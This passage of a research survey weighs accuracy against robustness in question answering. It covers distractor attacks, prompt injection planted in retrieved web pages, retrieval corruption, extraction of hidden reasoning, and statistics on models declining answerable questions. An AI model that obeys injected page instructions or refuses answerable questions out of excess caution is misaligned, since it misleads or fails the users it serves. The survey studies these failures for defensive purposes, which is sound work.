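If we treat F1 as the share of right answers, then on 100 questions the model gets about 63 right and 37 wrong without the rule. With the rule, it answers 60 questions and gets about 43 right and 17 wrong. The rule therefore removes about 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

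Some of the lost answers come from how the model represents text. Chen and Durrett found cases where the passage graph had no path from the matching name to the answer, because the graph joins sentences only where two phrases refer to the same thing.

The rule also does nothing for a question without a name, and it would not block an AddVerb distractor, which keeps the question's names and dates. Chen and Durrett chose the rule after examining the attacks they tested it on, so the 8.6-point gain is weak evidence of how well it would work against a held-out attack.

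### Rejecting an answer by its worst match

Chen and Durrett's second control uses the fact that a wrong alignment usually contains a pair with a low score. A fixed minimum score would not work because scores are on different scales for different questions. The method instead takes S_max, the highest score of any possible pair for that question, and subtracts the score of each pair in the chosen alignment from it. The largest difference is the worst alignment gap, and the model declines to answer if this gap exceeds a threshold.

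The paper's printed formula takes the smallest difference instead:

g = min over the pairs (q, c) in the alignment of [S_max − S(q, c)]

The following example, with invented scores and S_max = 9, shows why that cannot be what they meant.

| Alignment | Scores | Differences from 9 | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matches good | 8, 8, 7 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One bad match | 9, 8, 2 | 0, 1, 7 | 0 | 7 |

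With a threshold of 4, using the largest difference keeps the first alignment and rejects the second. Using the smallest difference would keep both and rate the alignment with the bad match as more reliable, so "min" is presumably a misprint for "max".

The threshold gave a higher F1 than the entity rule when it was set so that the model answered the same number of questions. It also applies to questions without names, and an operator can raise or lower it depending on how serious a mistake would be.

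### Coverage curves and BERT's confident mistakes

A coverage curve shows what an operator gains by declining more questions. It plots F1 for the most confident 10% of the model's answers, the most confident 20% and so on up to 100%. If confidence is a good guide, F1 is highest at low coverage and falls as the system answers more questions.

Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly. If those are the six it is most confident about, a confidence threshold can let it answer 60% of questions without a mistake. But if its two most confident answers are both wrong, a threshold strict enough to allow only those two lowers its accuracy on the questions it answers from 60% to zero.

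Ordinary BERT had this second problem on adversarial SQuAD. Chen and Durrett ranked its answers by adding the probabilities it gave to the start and end of each answer, and its most confident answers were very inaccurate. They suggest that BERT relied on word overlap and so was most confident when a distractor closely resembled the question. A confidence threshold would then keep many of the answers the attacker wanted. Ranking by the worst alignment gap worked much better on the same questions, with higher F1 at lower coverage.

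### A second model that decides when to answer

BERT's probabilities are more useful on ordinary questions. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT-base on SQuAD and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from an unfamiliar dataset. Answers to which BERT assigned a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the unfamiliar questions. Any single threshold is therefore too strict for one group or too lenient for the other.

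Kamath and colleagues' remedy is a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its only inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not seen and 1,600 questions from another dataset. A different dataset supplied the unfamiliar questions in the test. They used five datasets besides SQuAD and averaged the results over all 20 pairings of one for training with another for testing.

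The table shows the share of questions each system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

| How the system decides | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with 2,000 questions from the other dataset added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
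| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with 30 runs of BERT per question | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

In the fifth row, BERT answers each question 30 times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and the calibrator also uses the variation in the results as an input. This raised coverage at 80% accuracy by about four points, but it multiplies BERT's running time by 30. The calibrator itself adds very little computation.

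If BERT answered everything, it would get about 60 of every 100 questions right. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator has BERT answer 56 of them, 45 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Declining the rest avoids 29 wrong answers but loses 15 right ones. The calibrator avoids more wrong answers per right answer lost than the entity rule does, though the two tests used different questions.

The calibrator is most useful when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. When all the questions came from one source, it did little better than BERT's own probability. When samples of the unfamiliar questions were available, training BERT on them worked better than training a calibrator.

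None of the five datasets is adversarial. The calibrator depends heavily on BERT's probabilities, and without them its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6%. A distractor that makes BERT confident in a wrong answer would probably mislead the calibrator too. The calibrator was also poor at detecting questions that the passage does not answer, scoring 54.0 exact match on SQuAD 2.0, where giving the more common response every time would have scored 48.9.

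### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can decline by saying that it does not know. An evaluation should then report right, wrong and declined answers separately, since accuracy alone treats a declined question like a mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
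|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points. The two models tie when 22 − 26k = 24 − 75k, which gives k = 2/49, or about 0.04. The more cautious model is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

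*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed gave no credit for declining to answer.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

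p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would already be worthwhile at a confidence of 67%.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini would score −51, so a program that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0. The two models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want it stated.

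*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) told models to answer only if they were confident. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, and the models had no access to documents or the web. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, not by the number it answered. The next table converts the published figures into shares of all questions. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

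| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, and Jackson and colleagues class it as more reliable. It gives far fewer wrong answers, but when it answers, it is right no more often than GPT-5, because it has less knowledge. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column, while a company worried about the total number of false statements needs the second.

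Declining more questions need not reduce the number of right answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge about named entities, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of questions, but Llama gave wrong answers to 30.00% and Gemma to 58.67%. Llama must therefore have declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Llama seems to have declined mostly where Gemma guessed wrongly. Three other models, among them GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of all questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

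Other tests suggest that more cautious models also decline questions they could answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models which declined more questions about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. In a small test of 50 items, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined, but both then declined 10% of the answerable items.

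These are mostly tests of what a model remembers, with no misleading text. An attacker can also aim to make a model decline, in order to keep a fact from users. Tran and Kretchmar found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 tend to decline when a distractor contradicts the question, which such an attacker could exploit. An evaluator should therefore compare both coverage and accuracy with and without the attack.

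An operator can also set the level of caution with a calibrator, but may then have to refit it for new kinds of questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted one on TriviaQA and applied it to Natural Questions without refitting, and warns that this gives no guarantee about the error rate on the second dataset. Conformal abstention, an alternative the paper discusses, does guarantee a limit on wrong answers if the new questions are like those used to set it up. But the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. If a system answers 10 questions in 100 and gets 5 wrong, it meets a 5% limit even though half of its answers are wrong.

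### Reading each passage separately

A system that retrieves documents usually gives the model all the passages at once, so a single malicious passage can affect how the model processes the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG to prevent this. In its simplest form, the model answers the question from each passage separately, or outputs "I don't know", and the system combines the answers.

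For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote across the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, two of them false ones planted by an attacker. The false passages displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving eight. The attacker controls two votes and will give both to the same wrong answer.

| Votes from the eight genuine passages | Result with the attacker's two votes | Is the right answer safe? |
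|---|---|---|
| Everest 6, K2 2 | Everest 6, K2 4 | Yes |
| Everest 5, K2 3 | Everest 5, K2 5 | No, it is a tie |
| Everest 1, seven "don't know" | Everest 1, Mount Fuji 2 | No, Mount Fuji wins |

The right answer is certain to win if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of corrupted passages. This holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Testing against known attacks cannot guarantee this, because someone may later find a better attack.

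The last row shows why voting can fail when only one passage holds the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if false ones outnumber useful ones. They do not let the system rely on a passage's rank or date, because an attacker can manipulate both. An operator with a source that attackers cannot alter, such as a company's own manual, would do better to answer from that source than to give it one vote in ten.

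Isolation can also lower standard accuracy. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to answer where the film's director was born. RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages, but this weakens the protection. If ten passages include two false ones, the false passages can corrupt two of the five groups when the group size is two, and both groups when it is five.

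Free-form answers need another way of counting, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards rare ones. The language model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. For ten separate passages, this takes eleven model calls instead of one, but ten of them are short and can run in parallel.

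Isolation did not reduce standard accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events. Xiang and colleagues report 71% accuracy without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38% of the questions they could prove the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. Ordinary retrieval has no certified accuracy, since one bad passage may change any answer. In tests with two attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

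The difference between 71% and 38% is the share of questions that RobustRAG answered correctly but without a guarantee, and many of those answers might stay correct under a real attack. The guarantee also depends on the number of false passages. The experiments mainly assumed one in ten, which is reasonable if the search engine is hard to manipulate, but not if an attacker can publish the same claim on many sites. The language models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all much weaker than current ones.

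A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), samples overlapping sets of three passages, so the model can combine facts from several passages. It merges numerical representations of these sets instead of counting votes. In its default experiments, the system retrieves eight passages, one of which is false (20%, rounded down). That passage appears in 21 of the 56 possible sets of three, or 37.5%, so most sets are clean. With two false passages, only 20 of the 56 sets would be clean. Reading passages together therefore lowers the method's tolerance for corruption, much as larger groups do in RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's experiments include GPT-5-mini, but the default model for writing answers is again Mistral-7B.

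### Paying for robustness with longer reasoning

An operator can also let a language model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes attacks less successful. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini no training against the attacks and changed only how much computation the models used for reasoning.

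One of their tests, AdvSimpleQA, gives the model a SimpleQA question and a web page that contains the answer, but an attacker has added instructions to the page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". In other tests, the model solves arithmetic problems while an attacker tries to make it answer 42, or the right answer plus one. On such tasks, where failure is clearly defined, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

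Zaremba and colleagues contrast longer reasoning with methods that lower ordinary performance. Citing OpenAI's earlier results, they say longer reasoning generally improves it. If so, answers cost more and take longer, but standard accuracy doesn't fall. A model that reasons ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much per answer, on ordinary questions as well as attacked ones, because the operator doesn't know in advance which are which.

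The result has several limits. In some cases, a small increase in reasoning initially made attacks more successful, perhaps because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself, and the paper introduces an attack that tries to make the model reason less. For requests for harmful information, where it was often unclear whether a reply broke the rules, attackers kept finding wordings that worked however long the model reasoned.

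In AdvSimpleQA, unlike AddSent, the attacker adds an instruction but leaves the facts on the page alone, and succeeds only if the model outputs one particular word. A model that ignores the instruction passes even if its answer is wrong. Longer reasoning might also help with an AddSent distractor, since a careful comparison shows that the Champ Bowl is a different game. It is less likely to help when a passage states a plausible falsehood and nothing else in the input contradicts it.

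Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason longer. But this result assumed the attacker could not see the reasoning steps. When the steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

For example, if each reasoning step has a 1% chance of revealing something the attacker wants, and the steps are independent, the chance of revealing it is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. This matters most when the reasoning might contain a confidential document or harmful instructions. A service that shows its reasoning so that users can check the answers may therefore give up some security. Hiding the reasoning is not a complete defence, since Wu and Xiang describe attacks that extract it and risks for models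 that use tools while they reason.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that longer reasoning helps most when the attacked input is made of parts similar to the model's training data. It therefore predicts that models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, gain the most from extra computation. Its experiments used open models that process both images and text. If the prediction also holds for question answering, longer reasoning would supplement robust training but could not replace it, and small, easily fooled models would benefit least from the extra computation.

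An operator can check this before paying for longer reasoning by running the same ordinary and attacked questions at several reasoning lengths. It also helps to compare a stronger model with shorter reasoning at the same total cost, because it may do better on both kinds of question.

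## Deciding whether the lost accuracy is worth it

An operator who trades standard accuracy for robustness gets slightly more ordinary questions wrong and benefits only when a question comes with an attack. The trade is worthwhile if attacks are common enough, or the errors they cause harmful enough, to outweigh the loss on ordinary questions.

### The break-even share

Let s be the share of questions that come with an attack. Compared with a plain model, the robust model scores c points lower on ordinary questions and g points higher on attacked ones. If an error on an attacked question does w times as much harm as an ordinary error, the average benefit of switching to the robust model is

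s × w × g − (1 − s) × c

This is zero when

s = c / (c + wg)

This value of s is the break-even share, above which the robust model gives a better average result than the plain model.

Chen and Durrett's alignment model lost 3.1 points on SQuAD and gained 7.9 on AddSent questions with a distractor. With w = 1, its break-even share is 3.1 / (3.1 + 7.9), or 28%. In a batch of 1,000 questions, 282 of them with a distractor, it would gain about 22 correct answers on those 282 and lose about 22 on the other 718. The table also includes the BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained on AddSent examples.

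| Comparison | c | g | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment model, AddSent | 3.1 | 7.9 | 28% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Retrained BiDAF, AddSent | 0.7 | 35.6 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Retrained BiDAF, modified AddSent | 0.7 | 4.9 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The two BiDAF rows describe the same model. Moving the distractor to the front and changing the fake answers makes its break-even share more than six times as high.

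These percentages are imprecise. BiDAF's loss of 0.7 points was measured on only about 1,000 questions, and if the true loss were 2 points, its break-even shares at w = 1 would be 5% and 29%. The alignment model's break-even share could be anywhere from 23% to 34%, because the published BERT scores are inconsistent.

The break-even share also varies with the kind of question. In Chen and Durrett's test of universal triggers, the alignment model lost 0.5 points on ordinary "where" questions and gained 5.6 on attacked ones, so it would break even if 8% of the questions carried a trigger. On "when" questions it lost 1.9 points and gained 1.9, so half of the questions would need to carry one.

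### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives every point of F1 the same value. A three-point loss could come from three more wrong answers in a hundred, or from many answers that start or end slightly in the wrong place but that users would still consider correct. Having people grade a sample of the answers on which the two models differ would show which.

It also assumes that the attacks in the test resemble the misleading text a model will meet in use. Jia and Liang built AddSent to measure language understanding, which they contrast with spam detection, where resisting an adversary can be a goal in itself. Users may instead meet an outdated page or an article about another person with the same name, and a model that improves on AddSent may not improve on either.

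The break-even share also leaves out running costs. If the robust model's extra running cost is equivalent to losing k points of accuracy, the break-even share becomes (c + k) / (c + wg). The alignment model needs a semantic role labeller, a coreference program and a second BERT model. If running these were equivalent to losing one point, its break-even share would rise from 28% to 37%.

The share of questions that come with misleading text can differ widely between sources, so one figure for a whole service may not be enough to decide where to use the alignment model. Suppose a fifth of the questions draw on the open web, and 40% of those come with misleading text. The overall share is 8%, so using the alignment model everywhere would lower the average score. Using it only for the web questions would raise the average by about 0.3 right answers per 100 questions.

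### When an attacker chooses

So far s, g and w have been fixed, but a deliberate attacker can influence all three. Jia and Liang cite Dalvi and colleagues (2004), who treated tasks such as spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary and worked out the best strategy for each player.

An attacker who knows both versions of AddSent will use the modified one, because retrained BiDAF does much worse on it than on the ordinary one. Plain BiDAF does about equally badly on both, so retraining gains only 4.9 points against this attacker. The break-even share is then 12.5%, even if the developer's own tests contain mostly ordinary AddSent examples. In general, the operator should compare each model's lowest score over all the attacks that the attacker could realistically use.

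An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. AddAny, which needs many queries and the model's probabilities, lowered BiDAF's score far more than AddSent did. Limiting repeated queries and hiding the probabilities may therefore protect a service without lowering its standard score. This protection is incomplete because an attacker can prepare the attack on a similar model.

The choice of model may also change how often attacks occur. If F1 is treated as the share of right answers and 10% of questions come with an attack, ordinary BERT would make about 17.1 errors per 100 questions and the alignment model 19.1. But if the alignment model discouraged some attackers and the share of questions with an attack fell below 4.7%, it would make fewer errors than BERT did at 10%. The share could also rise, because an attacker who wants a certain number of wrong answers would need about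 15% more attempts against the alignment model. If attempts are easy to make, needing more of them might not deter anyone.

Attackers also choose which questions to attack. They have the most reason to pick those where a wrong answer earns them money or does damage, such as a question about a bank's phone number. A value of w based on the average question is therefore too low.

### Why the loss may be worth accepting

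The best argument for accepting a lower standard score is that some errors can do serious harm. Ordinary mistakes are haphazard, and many are easy to notice, but an attacker can choose a wrong answer that looks right and sends the user somewhere harmful. If such an error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the alignment model is the better choice when at least one question in 250 includes an attack.

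Once a misleading sentence succeeds, attackers can also copy it to other pages with almost no effort, so a month without attacks is a poor predictor of the next. An operator who needs weeks to replace a model may reasonably give up some accuracy for protection before any attack appears.

A third argument is that a drop in SQuAD score may exaggerate what users lose. If a model earns part of its score from word overlap, some of the lost points may matter little to users whose questions repeat less of the text's wording. The alignment model's results on unfamiliar datasets, where it did about as well as BERT or better, partly support this. For an operator whose questions resemble those datasets more than SQuAD, c could be close to zero or even negative, and the robust model would then be worth using even with few or no attacks.

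This argument calls for caution because, as Utama and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to reason better should still answer the questions that the original model got right, including those that a shortcut could solve. If it now gets them wrong, training may have only biased it in another direction. A right answer reached through a shortcut is also still right for the user, so the lost accuracy matters less only where the shortcut would fail.

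### Why it may not be

Many users may never encounter the attack. Neither Jia and Liang nor Chen and Durrett estimate how often distractors like theirs appear in practice, and a service that answers from its own checked documents may see almost none. If one question in 1,000 were attacked, the alignment model would be worth the lost accuracy only if an error on an attacked question did about 390 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

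The gain may also be confined to the attack that the developer tested. Kaushik and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can learn a classifier that is robust to changes in the data. In their experiments, training on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary ones, improved performance on other adversarial questions but worsened it on most unfamiliar datasets. An operator who counted only the gain on adversarial sets would greatly underestimate the break-even share for users who ask varied questions.

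A better plain model may make the trade unnecessary, because there is no break-even share when one model scores higher on both tests. There is reason to expect this on unfamiliar data, because scores there usually rose with the standard score in the 350-model comparison. A paper about how researchers report failures provides more direct evidence for AddSent.

### Old failures and newer models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against citing the failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's study, which tested models trained on SQuAD without the large-scale text pretraining that BERT and its successors receive. Later papers nonetheless cited its results as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

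The first three rows below are Bowman's figures, and the second and third come from tests by Zhou and colleagues (2020). The last two rows are Chen and Durrett's, rounded to match.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| BERT-base, as tested by Chen and Durrett | 88 | 62 | 70 |
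| Alignment model | 85 | 66 | 73 |

XLNet-base, an ordinary pretrained model that came out a year before the alignment model, scores higher than it on SQuAD and both attacks. The two studies may not have scored AddSent in exactly the same way, so it is safer to compare each model with the BERT-base in its own study. Replacing BERT with XLNet raised the score by 2 points on SQuAD and 5 on each attack. Adding alignment to BERT lowered the SQuAD score by 3 points and raised the attack scores by 4.0 and 2.4. Someone choosing a model in 2020 who wanted only better scores should have chosen XLNet.

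Alignment could still be useful, since a developer could have built it on XLNet instead of BERT. It is unknown whether it would still have helped, or how much standard accuracy it would have lost. The 28% break-even share therefore applies to a choice between two BERT-base systems and can't be used to choose between current models.

Bowman found the same delay in other research. Of ten randomly chosen papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The delay can matter a lot. On one small-sample test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical interface, reached 96%.

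Bowman also criticises a passage in which Utama and colleagues say that large language models have mostly become better at exploiting biased patterns, citing Bender and Koller (2020) in support. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, in the sense of a link to the world outside language. Bowman points out that we can't predict from this argument how well a particular model will do on a text-only task.

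Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick that model or one like it. He adds that absolute scores on adversarially collected questions don't measure a model's ability, because if a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect enough of them to give it a score of zero. The break-even formula needs only the difference between two models' scores, which Bowman treats as a largely separate matter.

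One reply to Bowman is that old results still matter wherever old or small models are in use. An operator who runs a BERT-sized model because it is cheap can learn a lot from tests of BERT. Another reply is that newer models have their own failures. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, false details in the questions lowered GPT-5's score by 69 points. Bowman accepts that exaggerated claims of success are real and harmful. His evidence is a good reason to test the current model, but not to assume that it will pass.

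### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

A model may be worth having for reasons that neither score measures. Chen and Durrett argue that inspecting alignments offers a way towards stronger question answering systems "in high-stakes settings". That benefit depends partly on whether explanations help people reject wrong answers.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this with more than 500 crowdworkers. Each worker saw or heard 40 questions with a system's answers, half of them wrong, and accepted or rejected each answer. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting an answer.

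When workers saw only the answer, they judged 57.2% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the results when they also saw the system's confidence, adjusted to match its real accuracy, and then evidence from Wikipedia too.

| Information with the answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 68.1% | 40% |
| Confidence and a spoken sentence | 75.6% | 34% |
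| Confidence and a displayed sentence | 74.7% | 32% |
| Confidence and a displayed passage | 77.6% | 30% |

Displaying the passage worked best, but reading it aloud gave only 70.4%, not significantly better than confidence alone. Longer evidence is harder to use when the listener can't go back over it. Users' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, since at least 80% of workers found the information helpful whether they were given confidence alone or any kind of explanation.

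Even with the best explanation, workers accepted three out of every ten wrong answers. About 60–65% of the errors workers made with explanations involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. Another 30–35% involved word overlap, the same cue that misleads models. For example, the system said that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and its evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League (NL) and American League". The right answer, 15, came later in the same sentence.

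These results allow a rough estimate of when explanations justify the lost accuracy. The figures for the displayed passage imply that workers accepted about 85% of right answers. Suppose a plain model gets 88 of 100 questions right and its users accept every answer, while a model with explanations gets 85 right and its users accept 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Users of the plain model then act on 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while users of the model with explanations act on about 72 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. The model with explanations is better if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Users of a system this accurate would probably accept more answers of both kinds, so the threshold may differ.

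Any model that answers from a text can display the passage it used without losing accuracy, so an alignment model has to offer something more. The closest test is in *QED* (2020), which highlighted phrases in the question and the passage that refer to the same thing. Its 354 raters could all see the passage, and they judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers. They were correct 67.5% of the time with only the answer highlighted, 69.7% with its sentence highlighted too, and 70.2% with the matching phrases added.

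Matching phrases therefore raised raters' accuracy by half a point over a highlighted sentence alone. The gain was larger for wrong answers, from 47.1% to 49.7%, but raters still missed half of these, even though they knew that about half of all the answers were wrong. The study's organisers also wrote the explanations by hand, to imitate a hypothetical model. An actual model's alignments would contain mistakes, though a user might notice a bad match, such as "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl", and distrust the answer. On this evidence, it is hard to justify losing three points of model accuracy for alignments meant only to help ordinary users check answers. Developers looking for the cause of an error might benefit more, but these studies didn't test them.

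Two other studies also found that explanations help users most when the system is wrong. In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (2022), 500 users judged ten answers to "how many" questions, and every type of explanation improved their judgements, especially of incorrect counts. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), explanations helped users predict whether the system would answer questions about pictures correctly, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong.

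Explanations that language models write themselves have a worse record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reached a similar result for reasoning traces and for explanations written after the answer, in a setting where users couldn't check the solution. It calls both "persuasive but not informative".

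One likely reason for the difference is that users can compare an answer with a passage from a source, while a model's own account mostly repeats its claim in more detail. González and colleagues similarly suggest that their explanations helped because they told users things they hadn't known. But people don't always examine explanations. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), adding errors to the explanations didn't change how users rated the correctness of the response.

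### What a rule is worth

Controllability is valuable mainly because it makes repairs faster. Suppose a service answers 100,000 questions a day, and a model that accepts rules scores 3 percentage points lower than one that doesn't, so it gets 3,000 more answers wrong each day. A new attack then causes 1,000 wrong answers a day. An operator can write a rule against it in one day, while retraining would take two weeks. The rule therefore prevents 13,000 wrong answers, which makes up for a little over four days of lost accuracy.

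With these numbers, and if all errors are equally harmful, the controllable model is worth the lost accuracy only if a new attack of this kind hits the service about every four days. If each attacked error did 100 times as much harm, one attack a year would be enough. The benefit also depends on the rule doing what the operator expects. Chen and Durrett's entity rule removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, which would reduce the benefit. Blocking a malicious source before the model reads it may be just as quick as using a rule, and it works with any model.

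### A procedure for choosing

1. **Name the threat.** Write down who could place misleading text in front of the model, what access they have, which questions they would target and what a wrong answer would cost. If the concern is honest confusion, such as outdated pages, collect real examples of that instead of using AddSent.
2. **Compare with the best available model.** Test the robust model against the strongest plain model that costs about the same to run, with the same questions and scoring rules. If the plain model wins on both tests, choose it unless control or explanation has a value of its own that users or developers have confirmed.
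3. **Test a held-out attack.** Let the testers adapt it to each model, and take g from this test and not from the attack used in development.
4. **Compute the break-even share.** Use a high estimate of c and a low estimate of g, then repeat with the opposite, to get a range. Have people inspect a random sample of real questions and the texts supplied with them. If they find no attack in 1,000 questions, the true share is probably below 0.3%. At that share, the alignment model would pay only if an attacked error did at least 130 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the estimated share falls inside the range, collect more data before switching.
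5. **Set a floor for the standard score.** Do this before seeing the results, for example at the score of the system that users have now. Without a floor, a large enough value of w would justify almost any loss on ordinary questions for a small gain under attack.
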